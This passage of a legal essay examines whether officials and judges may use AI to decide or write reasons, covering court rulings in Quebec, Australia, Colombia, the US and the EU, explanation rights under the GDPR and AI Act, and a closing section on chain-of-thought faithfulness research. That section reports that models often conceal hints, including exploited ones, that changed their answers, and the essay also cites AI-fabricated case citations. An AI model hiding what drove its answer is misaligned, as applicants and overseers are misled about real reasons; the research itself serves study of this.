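Quebec's Superior Court has since applied the maxim from *Morgan* to AI. An association of residential care providers had taken a dispute with the public health authority to arbitration. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan set the award aside because the arbitrator had relied on non-existent cases and scholarship that were central to his reasoning, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). As Sookman (2026) explains the ruling, parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to make the decision. The law firm Fasken notes that using AI does not by itself invalidate an award, especially if the use was minimal or concerned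 a side issue, but that handing the decision to AI or failing to verify its reasoning can.

The rule against fettering discretion bars officials from tying themselves in advance to a fixed policy or to somebody else's opinion. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The government refused the company an investment grant because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords allowed the policy, so long as officials stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An official who always follows a model's draft is arguably no longer willing to listen. Ng, whom Pasquale cites, thinks that people could use this rule in Britain and Australia against officials who rely too heavily on technology, but notes that American law has no equivalent.

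All of these rules concern who considers the case, not who writes it up, so an official who has read the file and reached a conclusion can satisfy *Tickner* and *Morgan* and still have a model draft the letter. The person considering the case doesn't always have to be the one named in the statute either, since the Carltona principle lets a civil servant do it for a minister. The case law therefore supports Pasquale's view that a human must consider the case, but showing that a human must also write the reasons takes a further argument.

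### A letter nobody had thought about

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian who had filed four years of tax returns late, owed the tax office about $1.16 million in November 2014. About $335,000 of that was interest, which his accountant asked the office to cancel. Ian Celantano, a tax official, discussed the debt with them and recorded that Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Celantano then entered some details into a computer template for bulk letters.

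The resulting letter said the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and could not later explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him it had issued the letter in error, and refused to cancel more than a very small part of the interest.

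In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter most naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel the interest needed "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The letter was therefore not a decision. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought the situation unlikely to arise very often. The High Court refused to hear an appeal that October, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

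Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He preferred to ask whether the official had been acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would regard the result as a decision. Kerr saw no difference between Celantano's position and that of an official who signs a dictated letter without reading it, though it contains a mistake. If agencies could disown such letters by pointing to what an officer had in mind, nobody could safely rely on the letters. He also doubted that the problem would stay rare.

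*Pintarich* is the clearest judicial support for the idea that a decision requires a mental process, but it is an awkward case for anyone who hopes the idea will protect the public, because the tax office benefited from its own failure to consider the matter. Kerr's reasoning suggests a way to avoid this problem. He pointed out that an act can count as a decision and still be legally invalid. An applicant could then challenge a refusal that nobody had considered, and a court could quash it for that reason. This would not necessarily have helped Pintarich, since an agency can sometimes treat its own invalid decision as no decision at all. The tax office did not make that argument, so Kerr did not have to answer it.

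Rabanos and Spaić go further than Kerr, arguing that legal texts can exist without any intention behind them. They describe an ordinance that the council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed in 2023. One of the council's 35 members had generated it with ChatGPT from a 49-word prompt and kept quiet about it. Pasquale could accept their conclusion without giving up the duty to consider, because their argument is about what can count as law, and a text can have legal force even if the people who adopted it breached that duty.

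### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla García, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on appeal in favour of an autistic boy whose family wanted his health insurer to stop charging fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT several questions, including whether an autistic child was exempt from such fees, and copied its answers into the judgment. The answer about fees matched his own conclusion that the boy was exempt.

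Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024. It held that the judge had not breached the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT, so the software had not replaced him. The court did not ban AI from the courts, but it held that AI could not replace a judge's own reasoning. It also set out principles for using AI, including transparency, verification and human control, and told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance.

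The outcome therefore depended on whether Padilla consulted ChatGPT before or after reaching his decision. This test is sensible but hard to apply to a judge who is less open than Padilla about when he consulted the software. It also gives the ChatGPT passages an odd status, because if the decision was already complete, they were at best reasons added afterwards.

### Quebec's guidelines

Quebec's courts have taken a stricter position. On 4 September the province's chief judges announced that generative AI could not do the work of judging "even in part", in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). In March 2026 the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* had reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment in a commercial fraud case worth more than $120 million cited cases that did not exist. The defendants are appealing, alleging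 that the judgment contains fake Supreme Court case law, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts were already working on rules and that the episode made the work more urgent. The chief judges did not mention the case in their announcement.

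The rules are in the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The chief judges describe them as recommendations, but the wording is not quite consistent. They list drafting the analytical part of a judgment among the uses they do "not recommend", then write a few lines later that judges must not use AI if its purpose or effect is to formulate the reasons for a decision. Judges may not even paste in a draft judgment to have its grammar corrected, though this is partly for confidentiality, since the courts have no approved and secure tool.

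Judges may still consider using AI to arrange facts they have already identified into a chronology, or to summarise testimony. The chief judges distinguish between descriptive selection, which reproduces what a witness said and in what order, and normative selection, which picks out what is relevant or credible and which only the judge may do. This distinction is difficult to maintain in practice because every summary leaves something out, and choosing what to leave out requires a judgement about relevance. This was Kiefel's objection to summaries in *Tickner*. The guidelines partly address it by requiring judges to check any summary against the recording, transcript or their own notes, though a judge who does this properly may save very little time.

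The best argument for stopping judges from using AI to write up reasons for a decision they have already made is the one from *Baker*, that writing reasons makes the writer think. Judges sometimes find that they cannot justify on paper a conclusion they were sure of. A judge who starts from a model's fluent draft loses that test. The Quebec guidelines come with an optional checklist on which judges confirm that they did their own analysis before consulting the tool, did not use its text as a starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking.

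Other courts allow more. In October 2025, the Quebec Superior Court itself began a pilot in which some 20 judges could use AI for draft judgments but not for deciding, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025). The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of October 2026 also cover that court's judges. They let judges use AI to improve the form of a text they have written but forbid them to let it settle questions of law or fact, according to *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026). So a judge in Montreal now has two sets of guidance that differ on whether AI may polish a draft judgment.

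### Courts rarely look into a decider's mind

A duty to think does little to help litigants if nobody can check whether the official thought. In the stockyard litigation, which went on for years after 1936, the agents' lawyers questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and which subordinates he had consulted. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morgan* (1941) that he should never have been questioned. Courts do not question judges about how they reached their judgments, and Justice Frankfurter thought administrators deserved the same respect. Later cases allow such questioning on a strong showing of bad faith, but an applicant with only a refusal letter can seldom make one.

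The first *Morgan* decision requires the person who decides to consider the evidence, but the second usually prevents anyone from finding out whether that happened. Courts restrict such questioning because officials would otherwise spend their time testifying about old cases, and few could remember what they had been thinking during one of several hundred.

In practice, courts discover a breach through evidence other than testimony. The Australian judges in *Carrascalao* had the times at which papers reached and left the minister's office, and the Quebec court had citations to cases that did not exist. In *Pintarich*, Celantano himself gave the evidence, because it suited the tax office to show that he had not been thinking about the interest. *Morgan* does not bind Australian courts, but it is still uncomfortable that an agency can volunteer evidence of what its officer was thinking when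 that helps its case, while a member of the public will find the same evidence very hard to get.

The duty can still be useful despite this objection. Judges also have a duty to be impartial, and nobody can observe their thinking to check that either. Most judges and officials try to follow the rules that apply to them, and the Quebec guidelines depend almost entirely on this. But a duty that relies on conscience matters most when an official is tired and the draft looks fine, which is also when the official is least likely to follow it.

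### When rubber-stamping may be justified

Ceremonial sign-off, or rubber-stamping, is approval without an examination that could have changed the result. On Pasquale's view, it is a plain breach of duty. Pasquale discusses *Rubber Stamps*, an article in which the law professor Adam Samaha is more tolerant of the practice. Samaha argues that rubber-stamping, though sometimes lazy or self-interested, can also be a way to get decisions of reasonable quality without too much time or expense, or a second-best response to an excessive workload or an awkward legal requirement.

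Suppose a statute requires a minister to sign each of 500 routine permits a week, and experienced staff have already examined each application. If the minister examined them all again, she would correct very few mistakes and delay every permit. Her signature is a formality, but that leaves nobody much worse off.

This defence works because a competent person has considered each application before it reaches the minister. If a language model examines the applications and the minister signs what it drafts, no person has considered them. A defender of rubber-stamping would then have to show that the model's decisions were good enough by themselves, which is an argument for automated decisions and has little to do with the minister's signature. But Samaha's point about workload still has some force. Pasquale's remedy for too many cases is more deciders, and governments may not pay for them. A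 claimant who is plainly entitled to a benefit would probably prefer a quick approval that nobody thought about to a carefully considered one six months later, but the case for insisting on human thought is much stronger when a claim is refused.

Samaha also considers "thoughtfulness audits", which would check whether officials really thought about the cases they signed, but doubts they would work well. Somebody would have to define rubber-stamping and find a way to verify it. Even random audits cost money, and the amount depends partly on how strongly officials respond to praise or criticism. In Pasquale's account, Samaha's most important doubt is that the people calling for more effort often lack the power to enforce it. A court can rule on who has the authority to decide, but it does not choose an agency's staff or run its audits.

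Verifying that an official did the reasoning seems at least as serious a problem. An auditor can identify an official who took only ten minutes to approve forty files. But an official who spends half an hour on each file and always agrees with the draft may be rubber-stamping, or the system may be producing very good drafts.

### Software that sets the steps

Software guided officials' reasoning well before language models could draft their decisions. Disability examiners who make initial decisions for the US Social Security Administration must use a program called eCAT. Its screens and required fields take them through the five steps that the regulations prescribe, and it turns their answers into a standard explanation that becomes the agency's official reasons. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, points out that the program also determines which options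 examiners see at each stage and the order in which they look at the evidence. The agency once reconfigured eCAT, without amending the regulation, so that examiners could no longer base a determination on a particular medical-vocational rule.

Talbert also gives the example of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool could make about people in detention. One study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

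If the duty is to reason for oneself, an examiner who can only fill in boxes may already be breaching it. Talbert does not argue this, and relies instead on the law of rulemaking, because American law has no rule against fettering discretion. Under rulemaking law, an agency must normally give the public notice and a chance to comment before it adopts a binding rule. Talbert argues that software can amount to such a rule if officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, if it prevents them from reasoning in ways the law permits, and if its output becomes the record that courts review. An ordinary change to a screen layout would not qualify.

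In Britain or Australia, the answer would probably depend on whether the official could still depart from the software. A fixed order of questions is not much different from the paper forms officials have always used. *British Oxygen* allows a policy as long as the official can make an exception, so a program should normally be lawful if it has a free-text box and the official has a real power to override it. A program that prevents the official from recording an outcome the law permits would be much harder to defend, even if the official had read the whole file and thought hard about it.

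A language model that drafts reasons does not close off any options in this sense, because the official can delete the draft and write the opposite. A claim of fettering would therefore need evidence of how officials behave, such as records showing that they almost never change a draft. Even those records would not be conclusive, since officials may leave drafts unchanged because the drafts are right. Talbert's concern about the court record still applies. If a draft omits an argument that the official might have accepted, and the official does not notice, the argument will be missing from the reasons the judge reads, with no sign that the software left it out.

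## The view that the stated reasons must be the real ones

A bank's scoring system, which has no data on employment, refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode. A language model then uses the rest of her file to write a letter telling her that her employment is too unstable. The file shows that she has changed jobs three times in two years, so a judge who compared it with the letter would find nothing wrong. If the stated reasons must be the real ones, the letter is inadequate, because her employment had nothing to do with the refusal.

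The false reason does practical harm. The applicant might stay in one job for two years, apply again and be refused again, and she would never learn that she could object to the use of her postcode. The false reason also misleads the bank's managers, who couldn't tell from the letters that the system marks down whole districts.

The modest version of this view requires only that the stated reason actually played some part in the decision. The strict version also requires disclosing whatever decided the outcome. American courts enforce something like the modest version, while European data protection law comes closer to the strict one.

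### A contrived reason for a census question

In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided that the 2020 census should ask people whether they were citizens. The only reason he gave was that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Census Bureau had advised against the question because it expected fewer households with non-citizens to respond and thought it could get better data from existing government records.

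In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court first reviewed Ross's explanation in the usual way and found it adequate. He had looked at the evidence, weighed the risk of a lower response rate and explained his choice. On the view that the text is enough, the case would have ended there.

But the record now included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Ross had started working to restore the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that voting rights were on his mind. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question, and saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself eventually approached the Attorney General, and the Justice Department sent a request that drew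 heavily on contributions from Ross's staff. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting the request, the Justice Department declined.

The Court concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived", and sent the matter back to his department. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the law requires explanations so that agencies will offer genuine justifications that courts and the public can examine. The Court did not hold that a citizenship question was unlawful in itself, but the government dropped it within weeks.

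An official who enters an outcome into a language model and asks it for reasons is giving it much the same task as the policy director had.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Roberts accepted that officials may arrive with firm preferences and then have lawyers work out a legal basis for them. A court cannot reject an agency's stated reasons just because it also had unstated ones. Justice Thomas, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an adequate explanation was sincere. He feared that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and draw the courts into endless disputes over documents.

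That fear seems exaggerated, given how much evidence it took to expose Ross. But needing that much evidence is a problem for ordinary applicants, because somebody refused a visa will never see 12,000 pages of internal correspondence. A department that kept its officials' prompts would at least have a shorter record to disclose. A prompt asking only for reasons to refuse would give a court grounds to ask whether the reasons were contrived, though it would not prove that they were, since the official might already have had them in mind.

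### Reasons that come too late

A year later the Court dealt with reasons that an agency had added after its decision. The Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme, or DACA, had given some 700,000 people who came to the United States as children temporary protection from deportation, and made them eligible for work permits and some benefits. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, issued a memorandum ending the programme because the Attorney General had advised that it was unlawful. A court found her explanation inadequate. Her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, kept the decision and defended it in a second memorandum, nine months after the first. Nielsen added that the programme was legally doubtful even if it was not unlawful, and that she preferred to decide such matters case by case.

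In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court refused to consider these additions. An agency with an inadequate explanation can elaborate on its original reasons, or it can make a new decision for new reasons and follow the procedures that requires. Nielsen had chosen to elaborate, so she could rely only on the reason Duke had given. That reason was not enough, because the legal objection concerned work permits and benefits, and Duke had not considered withdrawing those while continuing to protect people from deportation.

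Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule against after-the-fact reasons should restrain only lawyers arguing in court, and so should not exclude reasons given by Nielsen, the official in charge. The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". It reasoned that late reasons may be just convenient positions for the litigation, and that they force everyone else to respond to a justification that keeps changing. The government objected that a fresh decision would be an empty formality, but the majority replied that it would let the public respond fully to the new reasons.

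This rule would stop a department from having a model write better reasons once a case reaches court. It does not prevent the ordinary use of a language model, which is to write the reasons after someone has decided the outcome but before the letter is sent. Those reasons are legally timely because the agency gave them when it acted. An applicant would have to rely on the census case instead and find evidence that the reasons were contrived.

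### Italian teachers and a French limit on algorithms

European courts have instead asked what an authority must be able to explain about the system it used. After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign large numbers of teachers to posts around the country. Some well-ranked teachers were sent to distant provinces or to a type of school where they had never worked, while teachers ranked below them got better posts.

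In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of these teachers. It accepted that the ministry could automate a large and repetitive task. But nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure defective. It said people must be able to find out who built such a system, how it reaches its decisions and which data it prioritises. The authority must also explain the technical formula by translating it into the legal rule behind it.

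The same court went further in December 2019, holding that an algorithm must be comprehensible, that it must not discriminate, and that a human must be able to check its result and confirm or reject it. It also held that a software supplier's wish for confidentiality did not excuse the authority from explaining.

The French Constitutional Council had set a similar limit in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that allowed fully automated administrative decisions about individuals. It upheld the law on several conditions, including that the authority must control the system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the system to their case. The Council therefore held that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

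A language model does not normally revise itself between cases, so an authority might comply with the ban on self-revising algorithms simply by using one fixed version. But this would not help it explain in detail how the model handled a particular case, which is much harder.

### When a score is itself the decision

Credit scoring adds a complication, because one company calculates the score and another refuses the loan. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that her score was too low without knowing why it was low.

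A lender refused a loan to a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. She asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, if a lender draws strongly on the score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, or that the law covered refusals of credit. The difficult point, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), was whether a score could count as a decision.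 The CJEU relied on the German court's description of what happened in practice. According to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an insufficient score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU was worried about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank would have owed an explanation it usually could not give.

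The same reasoning might apply to a government department whose officials almost always issue the refusals a model drafts. The draft would then be the decision, and the department would have to explain how the system arrived at it. This extension is speculative, since the SCHUFA case was about a numerical score from an outside company, but it would prevent a department from avoiding the duty by having somebody sign each draft.

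### The procedure "actually applied"

Another credit case settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm added that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

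In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that CK was entitled to more than this. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK went back to court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation. If the firm's profiling of the claimant had produced a different result from the one it sent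 her, it also had to explain the difference.

The words "actually applied" make this a case about real reasons. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK an explanation that was fairly easy to understand, but it pointed to the opposite outcome.

It is less clear whether CK could check a better explanation for herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to have the formula, the value the firm assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores covering six months on either side of hers, so she could test the firm's account against other cases. The CJEU did not order all of this disclosure. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could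 not keep its rule that trade secrets generally defeated the right of access.

The applicant gets the plain explanation, and a court or regulator can check it against the system if there is a dispute. This is sensible, but very few people would fight for years over a €10 phone contract, so explanations would rarely be checked in cases that small.

### One credit refusal explained three ways

An invented example shows how these requirements work. Lena earns €2,500 a month and spends €1,000 of it on repaying debts. She has missed one payment in the past two years, has lived at her address for two years, and lives in a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted. Her bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 15 per cent, and it calculates that chance as follows:

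z = −4.4 + 0.05D + 0.8M − 0.1Y + 0.4P

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

D is the percentage of income that goes on debts, M is the number of missed payments and Y is the number of years at the address. P is 1 for districts on the bank's list and 0 for others. For Lena, z = −4.4 + 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 = −1.4, which the formula turns into a 19.8 per cent chance of default. The table shows what would have happened if one detail had been different.

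| Lena's details | z | Chance of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | −1.40 | 19.8% | Refused |
| Debt repayments of €825 a month | −1.75 | 14.8% | Approved |
| No missed payment | −2.20 | 10.0% | Approved |
| A district not on the list | −1.80 | 14.2% | Approved |

The bank could send Lena the formula. This would be entirely faithful but useless to most people, and the CJEU has ruled that merely sending a complex formula is not enough.

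The bank could instead tell Lena that it considered her debts, her payment history, her time at her address and the area where she lives. She would understand this, but the bank could send the same sentence to everyone it accepts. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how it used them, so a bare list would probably fail. If the bank added that all the factors counted equally, the explanation would also be false, because Lena's debts added five times as much to z as her district did.

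In a counterfactual explanation, the bank would tell Lena that it would have approved the loan if her repayments had been €825 a month, or if she had not missed a payment. Of the three explanations, this is the most useful to her and the most likely to satisfy the CJEU. But it leaves out the district, and a different district would also have changed the result by itself. A bank can choose the counterfactuals that embarrass it least while still giving only true ones. Since Lena has to be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used, the letter should mention the district too.

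The best letter would name all four factors, give the rough weight of each, and list the changes that would have reversed the decision. A language model could write this letter very well, but only if the bank gave it the calculation as well as Lena's file. Giving the real reasons is harder if a language model also makes the decision, because there is no short calculation to translate, and experiments have found that a model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it.

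### Who can demand an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions are exempt if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

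Only the regulation's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and legal scholars argued for years about whether people had a right to one. The CJEU settled this in CK's case by finding the right in Article 15, since people can hardly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. But the right is tied to automated decisions, so Article 15 does not guarantee an explanation of a system's logic if an official really takes the decision with the system's help.

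In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Under one change, Article 22 would allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could make it instead. The first compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to have dropped this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this. The Council's presidency circulated a further revision in May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The existing Article 22 remains the law unless the Parliament and the Council both adopt a change.

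Britain loosened its rules in February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation. People still have a right to information about the logic behind automated decisions. British courts may consider the CJEU's reading of that right but need not follow it.

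Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions that the GDPR right does not, because it applies even when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the system's use must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes, and some uses in employment, migration and the courts. The organisation using the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation, according to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*.

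A department could argue that Article 86 does not cover a model that only writes up a decision an official has already taken, because the official did not base the decision on the model's output. If that argument succeeded, Article 86 would not cover the use of AI most likely to produce reasons that are not the real ones.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date set by the European Union's *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024). In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but for the uses in Annex III it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation does not amend it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act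 became generally applicable.

Perhaps hardly anyone can use the right yet. The EU postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. For high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, the Act applies to operators, including the organisations that use the systems, only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank with a scoring system in service today could therefore tell Lena that the Act does not bind it, and will not unless the system's design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

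Neither the Act nor the amending regulation expressly addresses how these rules affect Article 86. The exemption refers to the application of "this Regulation", which is hard to read as meaning only part of it. A court that wanted to help Lena could still read the exemption as covering only the technical obligations that the EU postponed, but for now she would do better to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR.

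### Scores that Dutch officials could not explain

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when officials act on a score without knowing the reasons for it. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate which applications for childcare benefit were likely to be wrong or fraudulent, and sent those with the highest scores to officials for review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful discrimination.

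The tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to repay sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

A reviewing official in this system knew that a family was under suspicion but not why. If the official then found a missing signature, the letter could truthfully cite it. The letter would satisfy the modest version of the view, because the signature did play a part. But the official had opened that family's file because of the score, which citizenship had contributed to. A Dutch family with the same missing signature might never have heard from the tax authority. The letter would therefore fail the strict version, which even a well-intentioned official could not have met.

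The model was only part of the scandal. For years, the tax authority and the courts interpreted the law so harshly that a family could lose the entire benefit over a small error, and some of the worst treatment came from fraud investigations run by people. Honest explanations would not have changed the law, but they would have given parents something to challenge.

Authorities often justify this kind of secrecy by saying that people would game the system if they knew how it worked. The legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that this fear is often overstated, because gaming is possible only in limited circumstances. The Dutch case supports their argument, since parents could not easily have changed their citizenship to get a better score. Fear of gaming by applicants also does not explain why the authority's own officials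 had to work without the reasons.

### Human reasons are often after-the-fact too

Critics of this view can reply that people do not know their own real reasons either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed some of them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had chosen it.

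Unlike someone choosing stockings, an official deciding an asylum claim has a file, a legal test and more than a few seconds, but officials can probably still be mistaken about their own reasons. An official who dislikes an applicant early on can find respectable reasons for a refusal and sincerely believe them. Critics ask why the law should demand more from a machine if it tolerates this in people.

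The law does not always tolerate human officials giving reasons that are not their real ones. The Supreme Court rejected Ross's stated reason because the evidence showed that it was contrived. Courts tolerate officials' honest mistakes about their own reasons largely because they cannot detect those mistakes.

The bank can test its scoring system by running Lena's application again with a different district and seeing whether the answer changes. An official can't be tested reliably this way, because the first reading of a file may affect the second. It is reasonable to ask more of a system that can be tested, particularly when the same hidden factor may affect every application it handles. Pesch's bias test applies the same method to a language model, although the result shows only that a detail mattered, not how.

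A simple formula and a letter that accurately explains its result may meet this standard better than a conscientious official who does not realise which factor decided the case. That is awkward for anyone who objects to AI-generated reasons in general. Pasquale would still object that nobody had thought about Lena's case, but he could not say that the bank had misled her about why it refused.

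## Whether a language model's explanation shows how it reached its answer

When a language model both decides a case and explains the decision, there is no short formula, like the one Lena's bank used, to check the explanation against. Researchers therefore test the model's explanations indirectly, by changing its input and seeing whether the answer and the explanation change together.

Many recent systems, known as reasoning models, also produce a chain of thought, a working-out written before the final answer. If it were a reliable record of how the model decided, an official could simply put it on file.

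### Correct, sound and faithful

Suppose a city pays a rent subsidy to households earning under €2,000 a month, and a woman earning €2,300 applies. A caseworker has left a note on her file saying "probably refuse". A language model processes the file and refuses her application in a letter that gives her income as the reason. The refusal is correct, and the justification is legally sound because it applies the right rule to the right fact. But when the city runs the same file without the note, the model grants the subsidy. The explanation is therefore not faithful, because it omits the note that changed the decision.

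A model might also refuse her because of her nationality and give that as the reason. The outcome would be correct and the explanation faithful, but the justification would be unlawful. If her employer had sent the wrong payslip, a model could apply the income rule properly, give a faithful explanation, and still refuse someone who qualified.

The unfaithful letter did not harm this woman, but it points to a risk for the next applicant with the same note on file, who earns €1,900. A model that follows the note will refuse her too, and will have to give a different reason in the letter.

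### One trial of the hint test

The usual test goes back to work by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Young (2026) used a typical version in *Lie to Me*. A model first answers a multiple-choice question with no hint and picks, say, B. It then gets the same question with an added sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model stays with B or moves to A or C, the trial isn't counted because it provides no evidence about faithfulness. If the model moves to D, Young treats the hint as having influenced the answer and examines the chain of thought. The chain of thought is faithful if it mentions the professor's opinion and relies on it, and unfaithful if it argues for D from the subject matter without mentioning the professor.

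The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers that acknowledge the hint:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

If 40 out of 200 answers change to the hinted option and 10 of those 40 acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent. The test can only detect influences that researchers thought to plant, and occasionally a model would have changed to the hinted option even without the hint.

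### How often models disclose the hint

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planted six kinds of hint in questions from two standard tests, one of general academic knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Some hints, for instance, gave somebody's opinion, and others claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a complete one. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

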